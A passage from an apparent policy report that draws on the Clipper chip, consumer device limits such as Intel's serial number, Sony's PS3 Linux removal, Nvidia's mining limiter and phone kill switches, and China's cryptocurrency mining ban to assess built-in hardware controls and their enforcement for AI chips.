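The government kept pursuing key escrow after it dropped the chip. In 1995 it proposed that private companies hold the keys to software products, and in 1996 it renamed the idea "key recovery" and presented it as a service for customers who lost their keys. That October, Vice President Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption, up from 40 bits, for two years if they committed to building key recovery into future products. Licences would last six months at a time and depend on their progress.

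Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA Data Security, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and membership grew past fifty. This growth probably wasn't a sign of success, although the vice president's office took it as one. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help and others didn't want to say no to the government. Less than a year after joining, he attacked key recovery in *The New York Times*. Companies had an immediate reason to sign up, the export licence, and they could put off the costly part.

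The plan depended on other governments adopting something similar, and few would. France supported the United States, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright. By the end of that year, the policy had effectively failed.

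Jarvis and Martin tried to find out which of four pressures was decisive. They requested 55 interviews with people involved in the dispute. About 30% replied and just over a fifth agreed. The article lists 11 interviewees, including officials from the White House, the NSA and the Commerce Department, as well as industry lobbyists and privacy advocates.

**Public cryptography.** The interviewees thought PGP, a free encryption program that might have made escrow pointless, was too hard to use to matter. Denning said it had "no impact at all". Baker recalled that the NSA cared about large companies and assumed small ones would make mistakes it could exploit. Published expert criticism had more effect than the software. Jim Dempsey, a privacy advocate, said a 1997 report by leading cryptographers stopped officials from simply asking the public to trust them.

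The lawsuits over encryption exports were unresolved when the policy ended. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said that briefings to senior officials never treated the cases as relevant. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed, calling the rulings the main cause, though he also gave weight to broader public anger about privacy.

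Members of Congress introduced bills for and against escrow, but none passed. An earlier study (Pednekar-Magal and Shields, 2003) argued that Congress would have ended the policy if the White House had not. The interviewees gave this little weight.

Companies argued that they would lose foreign sales because no foreign customer would buy a product if the US government held a key to it. Microsoft led the lobbying, much of it through trade associations. In 1993 one association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, so buyers had alternatives. McConnell called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, did not think the failure had a single cause, but he said everyone understood that escrow could not work if companies refused to make it work.

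Jarvis and Martin conclude that the argument about foreign sales was decisive. George was the only interviewee who did not see industry as a big influence.

### How far to trust that answer

The eleven interviewees are a small sample, and they were recalling events from about 25 years earlier. Most of the people approached never took part, and neither Clinton nor Gore was interviewed. Lobbyists have a reason to say that lobbying worked, and former officials may prefer to remember giving way for the sake of the economy rather than losing an argument about privacy. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge most of these problems. McConnell's testimony is still hard to dismiss, because he was trying to make the policy succeed and saw the papers that went to the president.

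A larger problem is that grassroots protest was not one of the study's four explanations. The study covers it only where interviewees raised it or where it overlapped with the lawsuits. Kehl and colleagues argue that protest mattered, describing a coalition of privacy groups, hackers, academics, companies and politicians from both parties that turned an obscure standard into a national controversy. Most of that activity came in 1993 and 1994, when the chip itself was failing, so a study of why key escrow ended in 1997 is likely to miss it.

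Protest and commercial interests were also hard to separate. Baker said technology companies had long supported civil-liberties groups for their own business reasons. He doubted that the groups could have won alone, but thought the two together usually win. The sales argument depended on privacy, because foreign customers would have avoided escrowed products for fear that Americans would listen in. Officials seem to have accepted the privacy objection more easily when it also involved lost revenue. Protest and poor value probably explain why the chip failed, and industry pressure best explains why the policy ended, though the second judgment is less certain.

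Nobody really tested whether companies would have lost foreign sales. Baker complained that officials could have looked for a compromise, such as letting Turkish courts control the keys for products sold in Turkey. But "nobody looked too closely", he said, and no one was going to rely on the NSA for market research. The count of foreign products shows that customers had alternatives, but it doesn't show whether they would have switched. A government that wants to build a control into an export product should therefore have its own evidence about foreign demand before companies present theirs.

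### Clipper's own faults and the ones other controls share

Three of Clipper's faults came from its design, and a different control could avoid them. The most damaging was that it gave the government access to the content of private conversations. A device that reports only its location or how much work it has done reveals much less. This difference is relevant when critics such as Nvidia compare controls on AI chips to Clipper.

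The secrecy was also specific to Clipper. Officials hid the cipher so that nobody could use it without escrow, which meant buyers had to take its quality on trust. Engineers can publish a design and keep only the keys secret, which lets outsiders look for flaws before the design is in millions of devices.

The escrow feature did nothing for the buyer. Key recovery was an attempt to fix this. It made some sense for stored files, which a company may need to open after an employee leaves, but very little for telephone calls, because nobody needs the key to a conversation that is already over.

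Other weaknesses would affect almost any control that a government builds into hardware. Critics will suspect that a voluntary control is a step towards a compulsory one, as did 200 of the individuals who wrote to NIST. Such controls also add parts that an attacker can target, and any central store of secrets becomes more valuable as the system grows. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) warned that key recovery on the scale police wanted would sacrifice security and raise costs for every user. Its argument is strongest against systems that hold keys to people's data, and weaker against a control that stores only a list of devices.

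Physical protection can also be broken with enough time and money. NIST reported estimates that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse-engineer Clipper. Few criminals would have paid that to study a telephone, but a foreign government might well pay it to unlock thousands of expensive chips. Blaze argues in The Register's *Remember the Clipper chip?* that engineers can't predict how technology will develop, so mechanisms that a law requires today may look laughable in ten years.

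The commercial objection also applies to any control that a government puts into its country's exports, even if the control doesn't access customers' data. The objection is stronger when customers have more alternatives. In the 1990s, encryption buyers could choose from more than a hundred foreign products, as well as free software. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have had very few suppliers, so a control would drive fewer of them away at first, but it would also give them a reason to fund a rival supplier.

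## When do people accept limits built into devices they own?

Owners have generally accepted a built-in limit when it protected them and they could switch it off. They have resented limits that served somebody else, most of all those that removed a use they had already paid for. Four cases between 1999 and 2022 support this, but the sample is small and the cases differ in other ways. How long a limit lasted also depended on how many devices a single bypass unlocked.

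Companies designed the limits in all four cases, whereas the US government designed the Clipper chip. Officials pressed for only one of the four, the anti-theft lock on phones, which California later required.

### Intel's serial number

On January 20, 1999, Intel announced that its new Pentium III processors would each carry a unique serial number that software could read. Websites could use the number to check that a customer was on a familiar computer, and companies could use it to track their machines. Three privacy groups, EPIC, Junkbusters and Privacy International, organised a boycott within four hours, according to Tech Monitor. They feared that many websites would collect the same number and combine their records into a profile of whoever used the machine.

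Intel planned to leave the number readable and give users a program to turn it off. After the protests, it said the number would stay off until users turned it on. The organisers met Intel's executives for two hours on January 28 and continued the boycott. In CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), Jason Catlett of Junkbusters called the new default "a piece of sleight of hand", because PC makers decided the setting on the machines they shipped. Intel replied that every PC maker would have the switching program, on the hard drive or a CD.

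The switch was also weaker than it sounded. The Windows program would default to off, but Intel advised PC makers to leave a second, stronger setting on. *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature* (Gladman, 1999), prepared for a British civil-liberties group with help from Intel, concluded that on most PCs a determined software supplier could still read the number against the owner's wishes.

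Gladman did not object to serial numbers in principle, but he complained that Intel had presented its customers with a decision already made. He thought the issue was who got to decide, rather than the benefits and risks. Tyler's research on legitimacy would predict this reaction, since people want to be heard even when the outcome may suit them.

Bruce Schneier doubted that Intel's processor ID number would work, because a website had to trust software on the customer's machine to report it, and that software could report a false one. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared the scheme to Clipper, because wrongdoers would get round it while everyone else lost privacy. He saw one good use, tracing stolen processors, which were valuable enough for thieves to hijack lorries. This use had the clearest benefit to honest buyers, who could have checked a chip against a list of stolen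 numbers, but Intel had said it would not offer it.

In February two more groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt shipments of the chip, as Tech Monitor reported. Software makers mostly ignored the serial number. In December, Kirkwood (1999), in *Re: disabling Intel PSN*, told the Linux developers' mailing list that Linux disabled it at start-up because it was "not a useful feature".

Intel decided in April 2000 to leave the serial number out of its next chip. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) quotes an anonymous source at the company who said the gains did not outweigh "the bad rep it would give us". Officially, Intel said that privacy groups had not forced the decision, although a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity", according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). Microsoft told The Register that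 it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The anonymous source and Intel's official account are probably both right. The boycott made keeping the number bad for Intel's reputation, and with so few users Intel lost little by dropping it. Nextgov's *Intel: No serial number on next chip* (2000) noted that the number would stay in the Pentium III, and Intel removed it only from the last versions of that chip, which came out from 2001.

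Intel later put a similar number into its server processors, and hardly anyone noticed. In a 2022 message to Linux developers, the Intel engineer Tony Luck explained that it helped the operators of large clusters with inventory control. Intel enabled it only on server chips and locked it off at the factory in any consumer PC that contained it. Petkov (2022), who was reviewing Luck's code, replied that the restriction to servers "can easily change in the future". Still, such a number is more useful to a cluster operator than to someone with one PC at home. That is mildly encouraging for a registry of AI chips, although a list held by a government is very different from an operator's own inventory.

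### Linux on the PlayStation 3

Early PlayStation 3 consoles let owners install a second operating system, usually Linux, and use the console as an ordinary computer. Researchers and hobbyists did so because it was powerful for its price. The US military built a cluster out of 1,760 consoles, according to TechPowerUp.

Sony left Linux support out of the slimmer PS3 it launched in September 2009. Then Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), a notice posted on March 28, announced that a software update on April 1 would disable it on the older consoles too, because of "security concerns". Owners could refuse the update and keep Linux, but they would lose online play, which they had also paid for, and any new games or Blu-ray films that required the update. The notice drew 7,437 comments, some from people who never used Linux but disliked seeing a company remove a feature after the sale.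 A research cluster that stayed offline could keep the old software, but its owner could no longer replace a broken console with a new one, because new ones did not run Linux.

On December 29, 2010, three members of the hacker group fail0verflow, bushing, marcan and sven, gave a talk called *Console Hacking 2010* at a conference in Berlin. The group had completely broken the PlayStation 3's security. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that the group said it acted because Sony had removed the option to run Linux, and that it denied meaning to help piracy. The group also claimed that nobody had seriously tried to break the console's security before Sony removed that option, according to The Escapist.

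The timing of hacks gives this claim some support. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, an essay by a programmer who had studied console security for years, lists how long each device lasted before hackers broke its security.

| Console | Time until hackers broke its security |
|---|---|
| Wii | 1 month |
| PlayStation Portable | 2 months |
| Xbox | 4 months |
| Nintendo DS | 6 months |
| GameCube | 12 months |
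| Xbox 360 | 12 months |
| PlayStation 3 | 4 years |

The PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, so its owners could run Linux for about 41 months before the update removed that option. Hackers completely broke the console's security less than nine months after the update, well within the range for the other consoles. The essay argues that hackers mostly want to run their own software, and that they might never have broken the PlayStation 3 if Sony had kept letting them do so.

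There are several reasons to doubt the strong version of this claim. George Hotz, an American hobbyist, got past part of the console's protection in January 2010, when owners of older consoles still had Linux. That may well be the security concern that led Sony to remove Linux, in which case hacking helped to cause the removal. The essay argues that the slim model's lack of Linux had already provoked Hotz, but readers disputed this in the comments. In August 2010 a company began selling a device, presumably for profit, that let the console run copied games until Sony blocked it with an update. The PlayStation 3 also had the most elaborate protection of any console on the list, which could explain much of the four years.

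Hackers also have a reason to present their work as being about freedom. One anonymous commenter, who claimed to have written a console hack, admitted that the hack's anti-piracy features were there only for legal cover.

Removing Linux probably gave some very skilled people a grievance and led to the console being hacked sooner. It is much less likely that keeping Linux would have kept the console secure forever, given how much money there was in piracy.

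The lawsuits cost Sony little. Owners began suing in April 2010. A court dismissed their case in 2011, another revived it in 2014, and Sony agreed to settle in 2016 (SiliconANGLE, 2016). A judge eventually approved a $3.75 million settlement, according to Courthouse News' *PlayStation Settlement*. Courthouse News reported from court filings that Sony had sold ten million of the consoles in the United States, so the settlement came to 37.5 cents per console.

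### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for games. Nvidia tried to separate miners from gamers by introducing a line of processors for mining and limiting its new RTX 3060 gaming card. The card ran games at full speed but slowed down when it detected someone mining Ethereum, then the most popular currency to mine on such cards. The limiter cut mining speed from 45–50 million calculations per second to about 25 million, according to Notebookcheck.

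A limiter of this kind acts like a price rise. If a card mines at a fraction *s* of its full speed, a miner needs

1/*s*

cards to do the work of one. At half speed that is two cards, so the limiter doubled what a miner had to spend on hardware.

Windows Central's *Did NVIDIA just give up on slowing the RTX 3060 down* described reactions as mixed. Gamers would benefit if more cards reached the shops, but those who mined in their spare time lost some income, and Nvidia got a second product to sell. The limiter came only in new cards, so nobody lost a function on a card they already owned, which may be why Nvidia faced far less anger than Sony did.

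In February 2021 Nvidia said that users could not remove the limiter (quoted in *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*). A few reports of a hack followed, but some were wrong because the miners were producing a different currency. The limit did fail in March, when Nvidia published a test version of its own driver, the software that operates the card, without the limiter (Tyson, 2021, *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* called the limit "almost irrelevant" on that card.

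Nvidia revised the limiter for cards shipped from mid-May and made sure they would not run with the withdrawn driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. It could do nothing about the cards it had already sold.

The revised limiter held for about three months. In August 2021 the developers of a mining program got limited cards back to roughly 70% of full speed, so a miner needed about 1.4 of them, rather than 2, to match one unrestricted card. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, and the limiter no longer had a purpose. A year of partial protection might still have been worth having during a shortage, but it is hard to know whether the limiter got many cards to gamers, since miners could buy older or rival cards instead.

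### The anti-theft lock on phones

Thieves stole 3.1 million smartphones in the United States in 2013, nearly twice as many as the year before (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*). Officials in New York, San Francisco and London campaigned for a "kill switch" that would let owners make a stolen phone useless. Apple introduced one, Activation Lock, in September 2013. Owners had to opt in at first, but Apple turned it on by default a year later (PYMNTS).

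California passed a law in August 2014 requiring a kill switch on smartphones made from July 2015. The switch had to be on by default, which was stricter than the opt-in rule Minnesota had adopted earlier that year, according to E-Commerce Times' *California Lays Down the Kill-Switch Law*. But owners could turn it off if someone had told them what it was for, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's New Kill-Switch Law Targets Smartphone Thieves* (2014).

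The law had opponents, but their objections did not turn ordinary phone owners against the lock. Phone makers and networks had already promised free anti-theft tools by the same date, and a security specialist predicted in Fortune's *Is a mandatory kill switch the solution to smartphone theft* (2014) that hackers would defeat any kill switch. Adi Kamdar of the EFF wrote that "Technology is fast; the law is slow", a line quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for a smartphone kill switch*. Another obvious worry was that someone other than the owner, such as the police during a protest, might use the switch.

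Between January 2013 and December 2014, phone robberies fell by 27% in San Francisco and 16% in New York, and iPhone robberies fell by 40% and 25% respectively, according to figures officials announced in February 2015 (*Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*). London's smartphone thefts fell by 40% in the year to October 2014, according to The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015).

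California's law can't have caused any of this, because it did not apply to phones until July 2015. The New York and San Francisco figures also start eight months before Apple introduced its lock, and for most of the period owners had to turn the lock on themselves. The officials who published the figures had spent years campaigning for kill switches. Other things that affect street crime may also have changed in those two years.

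Thieves may also have switched to other phones. Earlier figures from San Francisco showed iPhone thefts down 38% and Samsung thefts up 12%. Elmer-DeWitt objected that such percentages mean little without the numbers behind them, and the later figures have the same problem. Let *s* be the share of San Francisco's phone robberies that involved iPhones at the start. The percentage change for all other phones is then

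(−27 + 40*s*) / (1 − *s*).

If iPhones were half of the total, robberies of other phones fell by 14%. If they were 80%, robberies of other phones rose by 25%, and some of the apparent success came from thieves switching to other phones. Under either assumption, robbery trends were better for iPhones than for other phones in both New York and San Francisco. This is decent evidence that the lock helped, but it does not show how much.

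Repairers and refurbishers also complain that the lock blocks recyclers as well as thieves. If someone forgets to turn it off before donating or selling a phone, the next holder may have to break the phone up for parts even though it works. The previous owner has little reason to help unlock it once it is gone.

### Why owners kept the phone lock on

| | Who mainly benefited | Who held the switch | Did owners lose an existing use? | What one bypass opened |
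|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's serial number | Websites, software makers, company IT departments | Owners, but only partly | No | Potentially any PC, through a program that gave false numbers |
| PlayStation 3 update | Sony and game publishers | Sony | Yes | The consoles Sony had already sold |
| Nvidia's limiter | Gamers and Nvidia | Nvidia | No | At first one model, later most limited cards |
| Phone lock | Owners | Owners | No, but resale became harder | Usually one phone |

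Phone owners accepted a lock that solved a problem they had and that they controlled, whereas Intel's serial number provoked a boycott. Severity can't be the main reason for the difference, because the lock can make an expensive device useless, while the serial number only identified a chip. The default setting doesn't explain it either, since the phone lock came switched on, and Intel's critics were still unhappy after the company promised to leave the number off. The comparison can't rule out that people had grown more used to such features in the 15 years between the two.

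Advocates of controls on AI chips often point to phones as a precedent. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, cites how the iPhone blocks unauthorised apps. This mechanism differs from the theft lock, and many hobbyists never accepted it. *Playstation 3 Hacking* records that they got round the first iPhone's restrictions in 11 days.

### One bypass serves everyone

Becker's condition for when evasion pays includes C, the cost of carrying it out. For a lock on a mass-market device, this cost is much lower than the difficulty of breaking the lock suggests. Suppose that someone spends D on finding a bypass, N owners use it, and each spends a further *c* on applying it. If the owners share the cost, each pays

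C = D/N + *c*.

If a hypothetical bypass costs $1 million to develop and $1 to apply, and 500,000 users share the development cost, each pays $3. If the lock were a hundred times harder to break, raising the development cost to $100 million, each would still pay only $201. Hobbyists often give their work away, so everyone else pays only *c*, the cost of applying the bypass.

A maker can repair the flaw, but the repair may not reach devices people already own. Nvidia's revised limiter covered only new cards. Sony had even fewer options because, according to GamesIndustry.biz, a thorough repair would have made existing games unplayable.

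Thieves usually can't download a way around a phone lock, because each lock depends on a record that the maker keeps for that particular phone. A thief who gets one owner's password can open only that owner's phone. However, software flaws have sometimes exposed whole models.

The owner of a phone also wants the lock to work. The person trying to get around it is a stranger who has one stolen phone and needs to sell it quickly. In the PlayStation and Nvidia cases, the evaders were the owners, who had the device at home and as much time as they liked. A company that had bought smuggled AI chips would be in much the same position, with more money to spend on removing a lock.

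## Did bans on cryptocurrency mining work?

Bans caused cryptocurrency miners to relocate or continue in secret, but they did not reduce mining worldwide for long. After China banned mining in 2021, worldwide mining recovered in about six months. Bans were more successful at the narrower goal of getting large mines off a particular electricity grid.

### How mining works and how governments ban it

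Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, has no central bank. Computers around the world keep a shared record of payments, and mining machines compete to add the next batch by guessing numbers until one satisfies a set rule. The winner receives new bitcoins. Hashrate is the number of guesses per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is 10^18 guesses. Electricity is the main running cost and the machines need little else, so owners move them to wherever power is cheap. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) found that Chinese miners moved for this reason every year. During the 2020 rainy season, when hydropower was plentiful, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

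Nvidia tried to deter miners through its graphics cards, but governments have mostly targeted miners' electricity supply. In June 2021 Sichuan reportedly told power companies to cut off every mine within days and ordered a "dragnet-style investigation" to find any others, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021). A former miner said working groups came to check that operators had removed their machines. Inner Mongolia set up a platform for the public to report illegal miners, according to Caixin Global's *Walls close in on cryptocurrency miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021).

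That September, eleven national authorities issued a joint notice against mining. It barred new projects and made success in stopping them part of how Beijing judged local officials' record on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021) explains that power plants could not supply mines even over private lines, a rule aimed especially at small hydropower stations.

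Electricity surcharges gave miners another reason to hide, because hidden mines didn't pay them. Mines awaiting closure had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Inner Mongolia charged 1 yuan and Sichuan 2 yuan, on top of commercial rates of roughly 0.7 yuan. A machine that draws 3.25 kilowatts uses 78 kWh a day, so its daily bill would rise from about 55 yuan to 133 yuan in Inner Mongolia and 211 yuan in Sichuan.

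The notice did not make mining itself a crime for individuals, but courts stopped enforcing mining contracts. A Beijing court declared one mining agreement void and then alerted officials in Sichuan, who had the mines demolished. Underground miners could therefore no longer safely sue a landlord or supplier, which made evasion riskier even where a fine was unlikely.

In 2022 Shanghai also made data-centre operators check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022).

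A country that imports its mining machines could also stop them at the border. China, where much of the industry developed, did not ban the machines themselves. The machine maker Canaan told Reuters that China still permitted companies to develop, make and sell them, as quoted in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025).

### China's disappearance from the data and its return

China's share of world mining had been falling well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The recorded share was zero in July and August 2021, then rose to 22.3% in September, enough to make China the second-largest mining country.

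These figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, which estimated miners' locations from their internet addresses. Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and shares out the winnings. Three or four pools told the centre which countries their members' addresses were in. According to the centre's *Methodology*, the sample covered 32% to 38% of world mining and came mainly from pools formerly headquartered in China. A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another place, can appear in the wrong country. The data put 3.06% of world mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

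Miners could hardly have found or built hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines within a month. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) offers a more likely explanation: many Chinese miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign relays in July and August and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones. If so, the recorded collapse to zero and sudden return are both partly artifacts of the relays, and Chinese mining probably fell steeply but stayed well above zero. A distant relay slows the connection and costs a miner some income, so Cambridge expects little of this distortion in normal times, but it gets worse under a ban.

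Cambridge's published sample ends in January 2022. More recent estimates come from Hashrate Index, a service owned by the mining company Luxor. It combines pool data with information on machine sales and firmware, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026).

| Date | China's share of world mining | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
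| July–August 2021 | 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

Another data firm, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15% to 20% in late 2025. Sales figures, which do not depend on internet addresses, also point to a revival. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, although some of the machines it sold there may have later gone abroad. A source at another machine maker told Reuters that local governments had built too many data centres, leaving spare power and computing capacity for miners to use.

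China's share of global mining has fallen, but the country probably does more mining now, in calculations per second, than it did when mining was legal. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's share at 12.2%, or about 115 EH/s. Before the ban, the whole world had roughly 150 to 200 EH/s, so China's 46% was about 70 to 90 EH/s. Mining in China may use less electricity than it did then, though, because newer machines do far more calculations per kWh.

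Enforcement has not stopped either. In December 2025 officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, and the head of a chipmaker claimed that at least 400,000 machines had shut down, removing 100 EH/s of hashrate. Harper (2025), in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang*, reported that several industry sources had confirmed a similar figure. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) put the loss at about 20 EH/s. The lower figure fits better with what followed. Philpot puts China's hashrate at 120 EH/s in March 2026, against 125 EH/s in mid-2025, so if 100 EH/s did go offline, most of it was back within three months.

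### Why total mining recovered

World hashrate hit a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that it had risen by as much as 55% by early September. On December 21 it reached 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. The low was about 70% below the December figure, a larger gap than the loss of China's 46% share would explain. Daily estimates are noisy, however, and some of the machines that pools recorded as being in other countries were probably in China.

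Bitcoin's design encourages this recovery. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines compete, once it has adjusted the difficulty of the guessing. If the network pays *R* a day and has a total hashrate *H*, a miner with hashrate *h* earns on average

*R* × *h*/*H*.

If a ban removes a fraction *b* of the total, everyone still mining earns

1/(1 − *b*)

times as much as before. Had China's entire 46% gone, the other miners' income would have risen by 85% at an unchanged bitcoin price. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) uses this reasoning to predict that hashrate will move to places without a ban and eventually recover, as long as the ban does not permanently lower bitcoin's price. A shortage of new machines can delay this.

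The extra income also goes to miners who ignore the ban. Each miner who obeys makes evasion more profitable for the rest, so the benefit side of Becker's condition grows as enforcement succeeds. AI has no such formula, although a chip shortage does raise the price people will pay for compute.

Many of the machines went to the United States, where hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 EH/s in August and 71 EH/s in January 2022. The American share had been growing before the crackdown, so not all of the increase came from China. Other machines went to Kazakhstan. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border and established Kazakh miners receiving many calls from owners who wanted space.

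### Kazakhstan, Iran, Venezuela and New York

Mining soon became a problem for Kazakhstan too. Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August, and its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October. The country then had repeated power cuts and, in January 2022, a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest. The government raised taxes, pursued unregistered miners and later rationed their electricity, but did not ban mining outright. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s and had dropped out of the top ten. These gradual measures seem to have reduced mining more lastingly than China's ban did, though the decline followed an unusual influx of miners, and low bitcoin prices hurt miners everywhere in 2026.

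Iran licensed miners but ordered them to stop when the grid ran short, including for about four months from late May 2021. Cambridge still recorded 3.75 EH/s there in August, during the stoppage. It recorded only 0.23 EH/s in January 2022, but some of that fall may not be real, because Iranian miners had good reason to disguise their location. Iran had about 9 EH/s by early 2026, which fell to about 2 EH/s after American and Israeli strikes in late February damaged the power system. Philpot describes Iranian mining as linked to the state, which used subsidised energy to earn bitcoin and get around sanctions. The government was therefore unlikely to oppose mining itself.

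Venezuela is a similar case. It reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, but its hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. Philpot's explanation is that the state does most of the country's mining, with power the grid can't otherwise use, and enforces the ban against private miners who draw on the residential supply.

New York's measure was much narrower. In November 2022 the state began a two-year freeze on new air-pollution permits for fossil-fuel power stations that supplied mines on the same site. Miners who bought electricity from the grid could carry on, as could plants that had already applied to renew their permits. New York then had nearly 10% of American mining, and the law did not affect most of it. It probably discouraged investors from reviving old power stations to mine bitcoin, which was its supporters' main worry. Almost nobody had a reason to evade the law,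 since miners could get electricity elsewhere.

### Success depends on the aim

No government can end mining alone. Mining shrank by about 12% between December 2025 and June 2026, but Philpot attributes this to bitcoin's price, which had roughly halved since October 2025.

Relieving a local grid is a more realistic goal. Closing a large mine frees its power immediately, and China closed the large mines that operated openly. How much power the ban saved overall is much less certain, because so many miners continued in secret. In Jiangsu province, investigators traced miners who together used 260,000 kWh a day, only 0.01% of the province's demand. Large parts of China still ran short of electricity that autumn, mainly for lack of coal.

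A ban may not be necessary to relieve the grid. Luxor's chief operating officer told Philpot that mines "can power down in an instant" when supply is tight, though Luxor sells services to miners and so has an interest in saying this. A rule requiring mines to switch off at peak hours would deal with most of a grid's problem and give miners less reason to hide than a ban would.

China's ban largely succeeded in moving mining abroad, and did so quickly. But the official reasons for the ban included cutting carbon emissions, and moving a machine abroad cuts emissions only if it runs on cleaner power there. Cambridge cites research suggesting that the ban made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse. That is plausible, because miners lost access to Sichuan's hydropower and some moved to Kazakhstan, where the grid relies heavily on coal.

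### Finding machines by their electricity use

Mining machines and AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they run day and night. A large site therefore shows up as a high, steady load on an electricity meter. Harper's figures for Xinjiang work out at 3.25 kW per mining machine. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 20,000 AI chips use 25 megawatts (MW). That is 1.25 kW per chip, before cooling, storage and networking, and newer chips draw more.

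| Operation | Power per device | Total power | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mining machine at home | 3.25 kW | 3.25 kW | 78 kWh |
| A warehouse of 2,000 mining machines | 3.25 kW | 6.5 MW | 156,000 kWh |
| A cluster of 10,000 AI chips | 1.25 kW | 12.5 MW | 300,000 kWh |

An average American home uses about 29 kWh of electricity a day. One mining machine would nearly quadruple that. A power company might notice the increase, but could also attribute it to electric heating or an electric car. The warehouse can't be mistaken for a home, because it uses as much electricity as 5,000 homes and needs its own high-capacity connection, which someone has to apply for and a utility has to build. The AI cluster uses as much electricity as 10,000 homes, which is more than the combined use of all the miners that Jiangsu traced.

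Those miners had about 4,500 internet addresses, so each address used about 2.4 kW on average, less than one modern mining machine uses. Investigators found them through their connections to mining pools, not by looking for large electricity loads. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) explains that these connections let investigators trace a miner's location, and from there an account with an electricity company. About a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions such as universities and state companies, where a few machines add little to a large bill that the miner doesn't pay. Small miners can also avoid the meter by buying power directly from a small hydropower station.

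Finding every small miner takes a lot of effort and saves little power. In November 2021 China's economic planners said they would concentrate on industrial-scale and state-owned mining (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*).

Inspectors can tell from a large electricity load that many machines are running, but not what they are for. When Inner Mongolia looked for a contractor to help find illegal mines, it asked for techniques to tell them apart from other data centres, according to The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia hires contractor to search for illegal crypto mining*. Anyone looking for smuggled AI chips would face the same difficulty. A 12.5 MW cluster would stand out in an otherwise empty warehouse, but it would be only 2.5% of the load at a 500 MW data-centre campus. Inspectors can use electricity records to decide which sites to visit, but they would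 then have to look at the chips.

### Why AI training is harder to scatter

An operator could try to avoid notice by splitting the cluster into a hundred sites of 100 chips. Each site would draw 125 kW, about as much as a small supermarket. Miners can do this easily because each machine guesses on its own and sends its pool only tiny messages, so a shed with a slow connection works nearly as well as a warehouse.

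Chips that train an AI model together have to keep exchanging results. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one full update is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, and a training run may involve 100,000 updates. If each site sent every update in full, the transfers alone would take about three and a half years. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster, so each transfer takes seconds or less.

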